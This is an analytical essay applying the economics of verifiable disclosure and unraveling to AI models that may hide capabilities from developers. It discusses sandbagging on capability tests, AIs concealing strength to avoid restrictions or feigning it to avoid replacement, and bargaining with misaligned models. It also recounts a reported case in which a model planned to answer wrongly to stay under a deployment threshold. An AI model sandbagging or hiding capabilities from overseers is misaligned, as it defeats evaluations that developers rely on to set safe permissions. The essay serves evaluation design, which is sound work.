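# Verifiable disclosure and the unraveling argument for AI reports of hidden capabilities

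## What the developer does not know and what the AI can prove

The unraveling argument is a result in economics about people who can prove what they know but do not have to. A seller, for example, knows how good a product is and can choose whether to show the buyer evidence of it. If buyers treat anything less than full evidence as a bad sign, sellers with the best products gain by showing everything. Sellers with the next best products then have the same reason to disclose, and so on, until only those with the worst products withhold evidence. The argument goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*.

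In the 2020s researchers began to apply the unraveling argument to AI. A model's abilities come from training rather than line-by-line programming, and a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI finds out afterward what they are, mostly by testing. Tests may miss some of them. A *hidden capability* is something an AI can do that its developer has not observed. The developer still has to decide what to allow the AI to do, and may one day have to bargain with it. Because test results depend on how the AI performs, the AI has some control over what the developer sees.

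### Saying and showing

Suppose the skill is breaking ciphers, and the developer has a long list of ciphers ordered from easy to hard. The AI's score is the fraction of the list it can break, starting with the easiest, so it lies between 0 and 1. At first the developer considers every score equally likely, so its best estimate is the average, 0.5, and it thinks there is a one in five chance that the score is above 0.8. The AI knows its own score. Economists call this kind of private information a *type*, so an AI that can break 70 percent of the list is of type 0.7.

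Now the AI writes, "I can break this cipher." This is *cheap talk*, a claim that takes no effort to make and that the developer cannot check. If AIs of every type want to look strong, an AI of type 0.1 has as much reason to write the sentence as one of type 0.9, so the developer should keep its estimate at 0.5. Every AI then makes the claim, and the developer ignores it. This is a simple example of an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behavior in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, and in which the developer's beliefs match what AIs of each type do.

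An AI can prove that it is able to break the cipher. The developer picks a random twenty-digit number, encrypts it with a fresh key, and gives the AI only the encrypted text. An AI that cannot break the cipher can only guess, with one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of being right. If the AI returns the correct number, the developer has *hard evidence*, meaning evidence that an AI without the ability could not produce. The developer has to keep the key out of the AI's reach, because an AI that found the key in a file could decrypt the number without breaking the cipher.

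Grossman made the same distinction using a diamond and a doctor. A jeweler can state a diamond's weight, and anyone with a scale can check it. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world tells the patient very little, because there is no agreed meaning of "best". Grossman also noted that some true and valuable information is too hard to communicate. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand the doctor's contribution to ulcer research. An AI whose ability shows only in work that no human can grade is closer to the doctor than to the jeweler.

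*Verifiable disclosure* means showing evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. *Silence* means showing no such evidence, whatever the AI says. An AI that writes confidently about cryptography but does not break the cipher is silent in this sense. Grossman treats a seller's unguaranteed statement the same way. If the seller could have guaranteed it at no cost, buyers assume it is false, and the seller might as well have said nothing.

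An AI's abilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited" (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*). An AI of type 0.7 can stop at any point up to 0.7 and pass for a weaker one, but it cannot reach 0.8. A demonstration therefore proves a minimum ability but not a maximum. If the AI breaks the first half of the list and stops, a developer who infers nothing from the stopping point now considers every score from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, with an average of 0.75. The unraveling argument is about whether the developer should infer something from the stopping point.

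### Permissions and bargains

Developers already use measured ability to decide what a model may do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter demonstrations of safety as a model's potential for catastrophe grows. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release only after a governance body accepts the safety case for each critical capability the model has reached. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI holds back a model of "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. Bergemann and colleagues interpret such policies as public rules that set a model's permissions according to its test scores. If a lower score brings more freedom, a capable AI that cares about its permissions gains by *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its ability.

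Bargaining is the other reason to care. Some researchers propose that developers make deals with misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, for example, the AI would stop sabotaging safety work, or reveal that it is misaligned, in return for money that a foundation spends on its behalf. What each side will accept depends on its *fallback*, meaning what it gets if there is no deal. The AI might keep operating under its current restrictions or try to escape them. The developer might use an older, weaker model that it trusts. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, the lowest offer an AI would accept depends partly on how well it could do without a deal, which in turn depends on its capabilities.

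A hidden capability can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose that acting alone is worth 2 to a weak AI and 20 to a strong one, and that either accepts any offer at least that good. A deal is worth 30 to the developer, minus whatever it offers the AI, and no deal is worth 0. The developer thinks the AI is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it offers 20, either kind accepts and the developer keeps 10. If it offers 2, only the weak AI accepts, so the developer keeps 28 half of the time, or 14 on average. The developer therefore offers 2, and a strong AI refuses, even though any offer between 20 and 30 would have left both better off. If the strong AI could prove its strength, the developer would offer 20 and the AI would accept.

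The AI wants to look strong in this bargain but may want to look weak in the permissions case, so its silence means something different in each.

Proving a hidden capability is also risky for the AI, because the developer can use what it learns against the AI. Much therefore depends on *commitment*, a promise that the other side has reason to trust even if the promiser would gain by breaking it. A developer can go some way toward commitment by giving the AI's payment to an independent trustee before the AI reveals anything. Typing a generous offer into a chat window does not do this, because developers often type false things to AIs in tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* is an attempt to fix this problem, so that models could trust a company when its offer is honest.

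### From product labels to AI

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom were both writing about sellers. Grossman wanted to know whether the law should require sellers to disclose facts about their products as well as forbid them to lie. He chose the setting least favorable to disclosure, a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once, and found that even this seller could not mislead rational buyers when disclosure was free and anyone could check it. Milgrom studied a salesman who has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one but may not misreport any. He called such situations persuasion games and thought they might also describe court cases and regulatory decisions. In a footnote, he credited Grossman's working paper from the year before with essentially the same argument.

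The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight when both could usually have agreed on a settlement better than war. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to misrepresent it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) applied Fearon's explanations to future AIs with general abilities roughly equal to or greater than those of humans. They cite Grossman and Milgrom for the point that the ability to prove private information is sometimes enough to bring all of it out, and they name this unraveling as one way such information stops causing conflict. They did not expect it to always work, because an AI may be unable to prove the relevant fact, or the proof may expose a weakness that its rival can exploit. For the second case they suggest *conditional disclosure*,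 in which one side reveals its evidence only once the other is bound to use it as agreed.

That work was mostly about AIs dealing with one another, while the 2025 writing on deals was about bargaining between an AI and a human developer. Redwood Research revisited Fearon's causes and observed that humans and AIs each know things about their own capabilities that the other does not, and that each might mislead the other to get better terms. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since included the general question of what strategic models will choose to reveal in a research agenda. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points researchers to the economics of both cheap talk and verifiable disclosure.

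Formal models appeared in 2026. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* uses Grossman and Milgrom's idea, but with the AI company as the discloser and its users as the audience. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* is closer to the cipher example. Its agent displays some skills and masks others so that the person hiring it misjudges what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues, funded by the UK institute, model the AI's abilities and preferences together. In their model the developer announces its rule in advance and sticks to it, which is an important practical difference from the 1981 papers, where Milgrom's buyer promises nothing and responds as suits him after hearing the salesman.

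### Does the AI act strategically?

The argument treats the AI as if it pursued goals and chose what to show based on how it expects the developer to react. It also assumes that the AI knows its own type. Neither assumption is obviously true of a system that was first trained to predict text.

The first assumption is weaker than it may seem. Bergemann and colleagues allow "preferences" to be read literally, as real but obscure preferences that training leaves in the AI, or merely as shorthand for consistent choices. The mathematics is the same either way. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, likewise hold that behaving as if strategic is enough. Their examples include Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode during it, and weeds that came to resemble crops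 without any planning, because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. Training could shape an AI in a similar way, by reinforcing whatever behavior happened to score well.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, during a biology test whose documentation stated that a high score would prevent deployment. The model worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay under the 50 percent threshold. It then reconsidered because it suspected that its ethics were being tested, and submitted the correct answers. One transcript doesn't show how often models do this, but it is direct evidence that this model could think of sandbagging.

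The value of a test record depends heavily on this assumption. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a developer who thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI is misaligned and runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned AI misbehaves at random 1% of the time, it passes them all with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, about 0.00004, and a clean record cuts the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But an AI that can recognize a test and behaves well during it passes all 1,000 whatever its goals, so a clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

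Suppose the AI is not strategic at all. Breaking a cipher still proves that the AI can break it, whatever led it to try, but silence no longer has the meaning that the unraveling argument gives it. If the AI attempts or ignores the ciphers at random, depending on some quirk of the prompt unrelated to its score, the developer learns nothing when it ignores them and should keep its estimate at 0.5. A developer who applied the unraveling argument, believing the AI was eager to look strong, would take its silence as a sign of a score near 0 and underestimate the score by about half the scale on average.

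Real models may well be strategic under one prompt and aimless under another. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent AI goals are, and that nobody is sure whether a bargain with one running copy of a model binds the rest. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told the magazine that AIs need only act as if they were able to make them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* makes that standard more specific by requiring that the AI behave better because of the offer and respond to whether the humans follow through. A developer could test silence in a similar way by telling the AI in some runs that a high score will bring restrictions and in others that the score has no consequences, then checking whether the AI shows less capability in the first set. A clear gap would be good reason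 to treat its silences as choices, at least under prompts like those. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that they are not choices, because an AI that doubts what the developer tells it about the stakes might behave the same way in both sets.

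## How treating silence as bad news forces disclosure

Suppose that the AI does choose what to show, knows its own ability, and wants the developer to think it is strong, as it might while bargaining over a deal. The list of ciphers has five blocks of increasing difficulty. An AI of level 1 can break only the first block, an AI of level 2 the first two, and so on up to level 5. The developer considers the five levels equally likely. The AI can prove its level without any effort by breaking ciphers in front of the developer, and it gets a better deal if the developer's estimate is higher.

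### An example with five levels

If no AI of any level shows anything, the developer learns nothing from silence, and its estimate stays at the average of the five levels, which is 3. That estimate is too low for an AI of level 4 or 5, which would get a better deal by proving what it can do. An AI of level 3 gets an accurate estimate whether it shows anything or not. AIs of levels 1 and 2 prefer silence, because the developer then takes them for level 3.

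The developer can also work out that an AI of level 4 or 5 would have proved its level, so a silent AI must be level 1, 2 or 3, and the average of those is 2. An AI of level 3 now has a reason to prove its level. Once it does, silence means level 1 or 2, the developer's estimate falls to 1.5, and an AI of level 2 gains by disclosing, which leaves only level 1 silent.

| Levels still silent | Developer's estimate when it sees silence | Levels that gain by proving themselves |
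|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

This chain is called *unraveling*. At the end, the developer knows the AI's level exactly, even though nobody ordered the AI to show anything. An AI of level 1 can break the first block or stay silent, and the developer will estimate its level as 1 either way.

The rounds in the table are steps in the two sides' reasoning and take no time. The argument also needs only one AI, and the five levels are the ones it could have, as far as the developer knows. An AI of level 2 would prefer that AIs of every level stay silent, because it would then pass for a 3. It discloses anyway, because a stronger AI would have disclosed, so silence would make it look like a 1.

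The chain ends in the same place whatever odds the developer assigns to the levels. Suppose it puts 90 percent on level 5 and 2.5 percent on each of the others. If AIs of every level were silent, its estimate would be 4.75, and an AI of level 5 would still gain a quarter of a level by proving itself. Once level 5 discloses, the other four levels are equally likely, so the estimate for silence drops to 2.5. Levels 3 and 4 then disclose, and level 2 follows. If the developer instead puts 96 percent on level 1 and 1 percent on each of the others, the estimate for silence starts at 1.1 and all four higher levels disclose at once. The odds do affect how much an AI gains by disclosing, and even a modest drawback to showing the evidence could outweigh a gain of a quarter of a level.

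Disclosure unravels the same way on a finer scale, but it takes more rounds. If scores can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, the estimate for a silent AI starts at 0.5, and every AI above 0.5 discloses. The estimate then falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and after ten rounds it is about 0.0005.

### The general proof

Economists say that types are *pooling* when they act alike, so that the developer cannot tell them apart. In any pool of silent types with at least two levels, the developer's estimate for silence is an average of the levels, weighted by how likely each one is. An average of different numbers is below the largest of them, so the developer underestimates the best type in the pool. That type can correct the estimate by proving its level, so it leaves the pool. The same argument applies to the remaining pool, so no pool of two or more levels can last.

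This leaves at most one silent level, and it has to be the lowest. If only AIs of level 3 stayed silent, the developer would read silence as a 3, so an AI of level 1 would go silent to be taken for a 3. Full disclosure is stable. When the developer reads silence as level 1, an AI of level 4 that goes silent is taken for a 1, and no AI of any other level gains by going silent either.

Grossman made the argument in terms of prices. When buyers pay an average price for products of mixed quality, the better products sell for less than they are worth. Their sellers lose the difference, and can avoid the loss by proving the products' quality.

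Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without using rounds. An AI of any level can secure an accurate estimate by showing everything, so in equilibrium no AI gets an estimate below its true level. The developer's estimates must also be right on average, which in the example means that they average 3 across the five levels. Since the estimates are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, they can average 3 only if each one equals the true level. If an AI of level 2 got an estimate of 2.5, the developer would have to be underestimating an AI of some other level, and that AI would show everything to correct the estimate. The proof doesn't assume that the AI is completely silent, so it also covers an AI that shows only part of what it can do.

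Silence can also be an equilibrium. If the developer resolves to keep its estimate at 3 whatever the AI shows, the AI has no reason to show anything, and the developer never has to act on its resolution. Milgrom considered such outcomes unnatural and excluded them by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to every report, even one he did not expect. A developer who watches an AI break the fifth block and still estimates its level at 3 fails that requirement. Something similar could arise in practice, though, because a developer known for dismissing every surprising result as a fluke gives an AI little reason to produce one.

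Suspicion can also go too far when no evidence can disprove it. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a hedge fund manager who can cut off the early part of a trading record, and investors who do not know when the record began. If the investors assume that any record they see hides a long run of earlier losses, the manager's best choice is to show nothing. The investors' response is sensible given their suspicion, because no record can rule out earlier losses. This cannot happen in the cipher example, because an AI that has broken the fifth block has proved that it is not at any of levels 1 to 4, whatever else it may be hiding.

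### Vague but true statements

An AI can also demonstrate some capability and then stop. Suppose it breaks the first three blocks and declines to try the fourth. This is *lower-bound evidence*, meaning proof that the AI can do at least this much. It rules out levels 1 and 2, and a developer who infers nothing further would estimate the AI's level as the average of 3, 4 and 5, which is 4.

The unraveling argument also works inside this smaller group. An AI of level 5 would rather prove its level than be rated at the group's average of 4. Without level 5, the average falls to 3.5, so an AI of level 4 also prefers to prove its level. Only an AI of level 3 has no reason to prove more, so the developer should read "at least level 3" as "exactly level 3". Similarly, an AI that breaks half of the full list and stops should get an estimate of 0.5 rather than 0.75.

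Lower-bound evidence is enough here because the AI wants to look strong, so it never needs to prove that it can do no more. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) states the general condition that, when a sender benefits from higher estimates, each type must have some message that separates it from all lower types, whatever the receiver believes. An AI of level 4 can separate itself by breaking the fourth block, which no AI of level 1, 2 or 3 could do.

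Both 1981 papers represent a statement as a set of possibilities, and the statement is true if the set contains the actual one. "At least level 3" is the set {3, 4, 5}. Silence is the set of all five levels, so it rules out nothing. A complete proof is a set with one member. The set can have gaps. In one of Grossman's examples, a seller discloses only that the quality is the third, sixth or seventh on a list running from worst to best, and the buyer concludes that it is the third. If it were the seventh, the seller would have said so, and once the buyer has ruled out the seventh, the same reasoning rules out the sixth.

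Grossman also gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. A box labeled as having at least six apples has exactly six, since a seller with seven could have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label has no apples.

A skeptical reader assumes the value the speaker would like least, which may be the lowest or the highest that the statement allows. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)*, contrasts gasoline with ground meat. A seller of 89-octane gasoline can truthfully say that its octane content is at least 70, and a skeptical buyer will assume it is 70. A label reading "not more than 30% fat" should be taken to mean 30 percent, the top of the range, because buyers prefer less fat. A developer who is wrong about whether the AI wants the estimate to be high or low will take every vague statement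 to mean the wrong end of its range.

Bonanno's textbook also has an exercise with a naive buyer, in which the seller can benefit from being vague. In the five-level example, suppose each AI breaks as many blocks as it can, and a naive developer averages all the levels that the demonstration has not ruled out. Its estimate is 3 for an AI of level 1, 3.5 for level 2, 4 for level 3, 4.5 for level 4 and 5 for level 5. Across the five AIs, the estimate is on average one level too high. The developer overestimates every AI below level 5 because it ignores where each one stopped.

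How precisely an AI discloses its level depends on what the developer will do with the information. In the textbook's main example, a product is of low, medium or high quality, and the buyer takes one unit if the quality is low and two if it is medium or high. The seller can reveal the exact quality, but a seller with a high-quality product who says only "medium or high" still sells two units. Milgrom therefore counts disclosure as full when the seller hides nothing relevant to the buyer's decision. Suppose a developer has just two offers, a small one for levels 1 and 2 and a large one for levels 3 and up. An AI at level 5 has no reason to go past the third block, and the developer will make the right offer without learning whether the AI is at level 3 or level 5. To find out, the developer has to make something the AI cares about depend on the difference.

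### The skeptical strategy

A developer can skip the individual rounds and start from where they end by practicing *skeptical inference*, which means reading silence or vagueness as a sign of whatever the AI would least like believed. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) made this strategy central to their analysis in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, as Bonanno's textbook presents it, chance picks the quality of a product, the seller makes any true statement about it, and the buyer decides how much to buy. If the buyer always reads the statement in the way least favorable to the seller, then under reasonable assumptions there is an equilibrium in which the buyer does as well as if they had known the quality from the start.

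In equilibrium, the developer never underrates an AI, although the strategy sounds unfair to an AI of level 4, whose silence would be treated as proof that it is a 1. The AI knows this in advance and can avoid it by disclosing its level, which it can do without any penalty. The strategy penalizes hiding by three levels for an AI of level 4 and not at all for an AI of level 1.

To use this rule, the developer has to know which way the AI wants to push the developer's estimate and what the AI could have proved. For example, if the developer mistakenly thinks that an AI of level 4 could not have broken the fourth block in the time allowed, it will excuse a silence that should have counted against the AI. The developer does not need to know how likely each level is, because the rule "assume the lowest level consistent with what the AI has shown" is the same whether the developer starts with 90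 percent probability on level 5 or 96 percent on level 1.

Grossman stressed that his buyers need no past experience with the seller to treat silence as bad news. They ask who would profit from saying nothing, and conclude that only the seller with the worst product would. A developer can reason the same way about the first AI model of its kind, even though nobody has good estimates of how likely such a model is to hide a capability.

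The developer may still find it hard to learn what it needs to know. Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a single interested party can be enough if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. If the decision maker lacks these advantages, competition generally does not make up for them. One exception is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. By that logic, a developer who is unsure what to ask an AI would get little help from a second AI that also gains from a high estimate. A second AI that gains from a low estimate would be more useful, provided that it can check the first one's demonstrations for shortcuts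 and prove what it finds.

Treating silence as bad news requires knowing what to ask. Grossman pointed out in a footnote that so many things can be wrong with a house that a buyer may not know what to ask about. A buyer who asks about the drains and gets no answer can assume the worst, but one who has never thought about drains won't notice that the seller hasn't mentioned them. Similarly, an AI might break all five blocks only because every test message happened to be in English. A developer that never asks about other languages will overestimate the AI, even if it correctly interprets everything it was shown. If the developer asks about them specifically, it can draw a conclusion when the AI provides no evidence.

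Requiring disclosure of everything relevant is a poor substitute for treating silence as bad news. Grossman observed that securities law requires issuers of new stock to disclose all material facts, and that issuers who fear lawsuits disclose enormous amounts of information, some of it irrelevant. Buyers then have to pay to interpret it, and may no longer be able to tell good issuers from bad ones. An AI that faces a penalty for any omission could overwhelm its developer with information in the same way.

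The developer may also lack the time to look at everything. Milgrom analyzed a version in which the seller has many pieces of data and the buyer can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the seller shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst of those shown. Suppose an AI has ten unrelated skills, each with a score from 0 to 100, and the developer can watch three demonstrations. The AI shows scores of 90, 85 and 80. Since the developer knows that the AI picked its best results, it should conclude that the other seven scores are all 80 or lower. If it first considered all scores equally likely, its estimate for each of the seven falls from 50 to 40. If the AI gave only two demonstrations, a developer who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume the worst about every skill the AI did not show.

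### What the argument requires

The 1981 result depends on strong assumptions, and Milgrom and Grossman acknowledged several of them. Milgrom noted that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and called this an extreme form of the idea that reports can be checked. Grossman wrote that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly and asked readers to treat his conclusions about disclosure law with extreme caution in such cases. Costs also affect how much evidence exists, and Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) considers whether sellers who have to pay for tests will test too little or too much.

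A further problem is that the sender may be able to choose what to find out. In Escudé's model, the sender investigates in secret before speaking. As long as it can prove something better than what the receiver already believes, the receiver learns everything the sender found out. But the sender can still influence the receiver by choosing not to learn some things. For example, an AI could avoid ever trying the fifth block, so that it has no result to hide.

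For silence to reveal an AI's level as it does in the five-level example, all of the following have to hold:

1. The AI has the evidence. It may be unaware of its own skill, or unable to perform reliably when the developer is watching.
2. The developer knows that the AI has the evidence. If an AI might really have nothing to show, a capable one can use that as an excuse.
3. Showing the evidence is free. A long demonstration may use up time or computing power that the AI wants for something else.
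4. The proof is complete, in that each level can show something that no lower level could. If humans cannot grade the hardest work, levels 4 and 5 will look the same.
5. The AI always prefers a higher estimate. It may want to look strong in a bargain but weak in a test that decides its permissions.
6. The developer draws the inference. An evaluator may record a refusal as "no result" and leave the old estimate in place.
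7. Disclosure changes nothing except the developer's belief. An AI that proves it can break a widely used cipher may also show the developer how to do it.

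## Working out whether the AI gains by looking strong or weak

Unraveling starts only if the strongest AIs want the developer to know how strong they are. An AI that wants to look weak has no reason to prove its strength. Its failures don't prove that it is weak either, because even an AI of level 5 can deliberately give wrong answers, run out of time or say that the problem is too hard.

### The four cases

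Lower-bound evidence was enough for full disclosure in the cipher example because the AI wanted to look strong. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, showed that the opposite evidence is enough for a sender who wants a lower estimate: each type must be able to prove that it is at least as low as it really is. With five equally likely levels, there are four cases:

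| | The AI can prove "at least this level" | The AI can prove "at most this level" |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wants to look strong | The strongest disclose first, and silence ends up meaning level 1 | No level gains by disclosing, and the estimate for silence stays at 3 |
| The AI wants to look weak | No level gains by disclosing, and the estimate for silence stays at 3 | The weakest disclose first, and silence ends up meaning level 5 |

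The bottom right case is the earlier example in reverse. An estimate of 3 is too high for AIs of levels 1 and 2, so they prove their limits. The AIs still silent are then levels 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4, so AIs of level 3 prove their limits too. AIs of level 4 then do the same, and only those of level 5 stay silent.

An AI bargaining for better terms is in the top left case, where the unraveling argument works. An AI that expects a high score to bring restrictions is in the bottom left case. If it is strong, it can prove its strength but doesn't want to, and if it is weak, it has no way to prove that.

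In the bottom left case the developer learns nothing, even from partial demonstrations. A strong AI can give any demonstration a weaker one can, so if it wants a low estimate, it never gets a higher one than the weaker AI. But if the developer's estimates are right on average, AIs with higher estimates must be stronger on average. Both can be true only if AIs of every level get the same estimate, which is 3.

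Confusing the two rows can be a serious mistake. If a developer interprets silence in a permissions test as it would in a bargain, it will assume that every silent AI is level 1. It will then underestimate a level 5 AI by four levels and give the most dangerous AI the freedom meant for the least dangerous. Assuming that every silent AI is level 5 is also wrong, by two levels on average. This assumption does not start an unraveling, because a level 1 AI cannot correct the developer.

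To find the right row, a developer can list the decisions that depend on its estimate and ask whether the AI would like each outcome more or less if the estimate rose. The answer may differ between skills. For example, an AI might gain by looking good at writing software but bad at breaking into networks. Its silence about writing software would then suggest that it is weak at it, while its silence about breaking into networks would be uninformative.

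Moving to the right-hand column would require evidence that does not depend on the AI's cooperation. Researchers have tried to bring out hidden abilities by adding a little random noise to a model, and Bergemann and colleagues note that this might deter some kinds of sandbagging. If such a method reliably exposed everything a model could do, a weak AI could show that it was weak by agreeing to the test, and refusing would again count against it.

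### Inference and precaution

A developer may have good reason to restrict silent AIs even when silence doesn't indicate whether an AI is strong or weak. Suppose 20 percent of AIs are strong, and all AIs are silent. The developer loses 10 on average by leaving a strong AI unrestricted, and 1 in lost work by restricting a weak one. It loses nothing in the other two cases. Restricting every silent AI then gives an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 per AI, and restricting none gives 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the developer should restrict them all.

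Restricting a silent AI is a precaution, and the probability that it is strong is still 20 percent. With these losses, restricting is worthwhile whenever that probability is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The difference matters if strong AIs are rarer. If only 5 percent of AIs were strong, the average loss per AI would be 0.95 from restricting them all and 0.5 from restricting none. A developer that took silence as proof of strength would still restrict them all, and would lose almost twice as much as it needed to. It would also see little point in looking for better tests, since it would think it already knew that the AIs were strong. In the original example, a test that could tell strong AIs from weak ones would reduce the loss by 0.8 per AI.

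Restricting silent AIs doesn't make the strong ones reveal their capabilities either. If they did, the developer would know that the silent ones were weak and would want to lift their restrictions. A strong AI would then gain by staying silent.

### AIs with both motives

If the developer uses the same estimate of an AI's capabilities to bargain with it and to set its permissions, the AI's incentive to disclose depends on whether it gains more by looking strong or by looking weak. Suppose each additional level in the estimate brings the AI a payment worth 3 but takes away freedom worth 2. The AI gains 1 on balance, so it wants to look strong and the ordinary unraveling argument applies. If the two numbers were reversed, it would want to look weak, and the developer would learn nothing from its silence.

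The developer often will not know which motive is larger. Suppose that 20 percent of AIs are strong, as before, and that half of the strong ones and half of the weak ones want to look strong. The strong AIs that want to look strong, 10 percent of the total, prove it. The other 90 percent are silent, and one in nine of those is strong. Silence therefore lowers the probability that an AI is strong from 20 to about 11 percent, a much smaller drop than full unraveling would produce. That is still above the 9 percent below which restricting stops being worthwhile.

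In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) give a method for checking other combinations of motives. They draw an arrow from each type to every type it would rather be taken for. A skeptical reader should attribute a vague statement to a *worst-case type*, meaning one that could have made the statement and that no other type able to make it would rather be taken for. With a finite number of types, every possible statement has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows never form a loop. If there are no loops, full disclosure is possible as long as each type has its own piece of evidence for which it is a worst-case type.

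In a permissions test, the arrows run from each level to all the lower ones, so they form no loop, and the worst-case type for silence is level 5. But level 1 has no evidence for which it is the worst case, because a level 5 AI can show everything that a level 1 AI can show and wants to be taken for level 1.

An AI might want to look middling if its developer retires models that seem useless and locks down models that seem dangerous. An AI of any level would then want the estimate to be 3. Hagenbach and colleagues show that loops cannot arise when all types agree on how they would like to be seen. Here a skeptical developer would attribute a vague statement to whichever level is farthest from 3. An AI of level 3 would need to prove that its level is exactly 3, but it can prove only that its level is at least 3. So a developer that sees an AI break the third block and stop should allow for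 levels 4 and 5 as well.

What the AI wants may also depend on how strong it is. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result to senders of this kind. As Mathis restates their conditions, the action that each side prefers rises with the sender's type, and the sender's bias either always runs in the same direction or makes low types want to seem lower and high types want to seem higher. In Mathis's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides whether to authorize surgery. Both want more intrusive surgery if the condition is worse. But a relatively healthy patient wants more surgery than the doctor wants to perform, and a very sick one wants less, so the doctor is tempted to understate mild conditions and exaggerate severe ones. If the doctor is vague, the patient should assume the condition in the middle,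 where they agree on the treatment, because a doctor who had seen any other condition would want to move the patient's belief away from the middle.

AIs could have outward motives, meaning that weak ones want to look weaker and strong ones want to look stronger, if weak AIs have little to bargain with and mostly fear restrictions, while strong ones could negotiate a good deal. Suppose levels 1 and 2 want to look weaker than they are, levels 4 and 5 want to look stronger, and level 3 wants an accurate estimate. If each level could prove both a minimum and a maximum, the developer could learn every AI's level. If they can prove only a minimum, levels 3, 4 and 5 prove theirs and levels 1 and 2 stay silent. The unraveling is then only partial, because the developer can't tell levels 1 and 2 apart and estimates silent AIs at 1.5.

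The reverse pattern is harder to deal with. A strong AI may want to pass for weak because it fears restrictions, while a weak one may want to pass for strong because it fears replacement. The arrows showing which type wants to pass for which then form a loop. If the developer assumes silent AIs are weak, the strong ones stay silent, and the reverse happens if it assumes they are strong. Adding more kinds of evidence does not always help. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example in which one additional message eliminates the skeptical equilibrium. Loops do not arise if the distortions are mild enough, as when a strong AI wants to seem slightly weaker and a weak one slightly stronger, but neither wants to be mistaken for the other.

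Even with a loop, a developer might force disclosure by responding to silence in a way that both kinds of AI dislike. Hagenbach and colleagues describe a decision maker who can adopt policy A, policy B or keep the status quo, and an expert whose information may favor one policy while the expert secretly prefers the other. Full disclosure is possible if the expert prefers either policy to the status quo, and the decision maker likes the status quo at least as much as picking a policy at random. If either condition fails, the decision maker can at best identify the experts whose information matches their preference. Both conditions could hold for a developer that switches off silent AIs, but the threat would work only on AIs that have evidence to show. A weak AI that cannot prove its weakness would be switched off even if it were willing to disclose it.

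### Permissions that never fall with proved ability

The developer decides what happens after the AI demonstrates a capability, and so can change whether the AI gains by looking strong or weak. Bergemann and colleagues work out which permission rules, fixed in advance, lead the AI to show everything it can do. They count many things besides test scores as proof, including the AI's record during a trial deployment and the actions it proposes for approval.

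Their model of sandbagging represents every action as a number from 0 to 1. For an AI that maintains software, 0 might mean leaving the code alone and 1 might mean rewriting all of it. Each job has a right amount of change, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and which the AI knows but the developer does not. The AI's capability, *c*, is the largest change it can make. Its bias, *b*, is how much more change it prefers than the right amount. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and the amount the AI makes, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

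The developer cannot check how much change is right for each job, but it can cap how much the AI may change. The AI then makes the change it prefers, unless its capability or the cap limits it to a smaller one. The cap could represent a limit on spending or on access to tools.

Raising a cap helps on jobs where the right change is larger than the cap, but hurts on jobs where the right change is smaller than the cap and the AI would like to go beyond it. For a cap *a* and an AI with bias *b*, the benefit is proportional to (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup> and the harm to *b*<sup>2</sup>. They balance when the cap is 1 − *b*, so an AI with a bias of 0.25 should get a cap of 0.75. A cap above the AI's capability, *c*, makes no difference, so if the developer knew both *b* and *c*, the ideal cap would be the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*.

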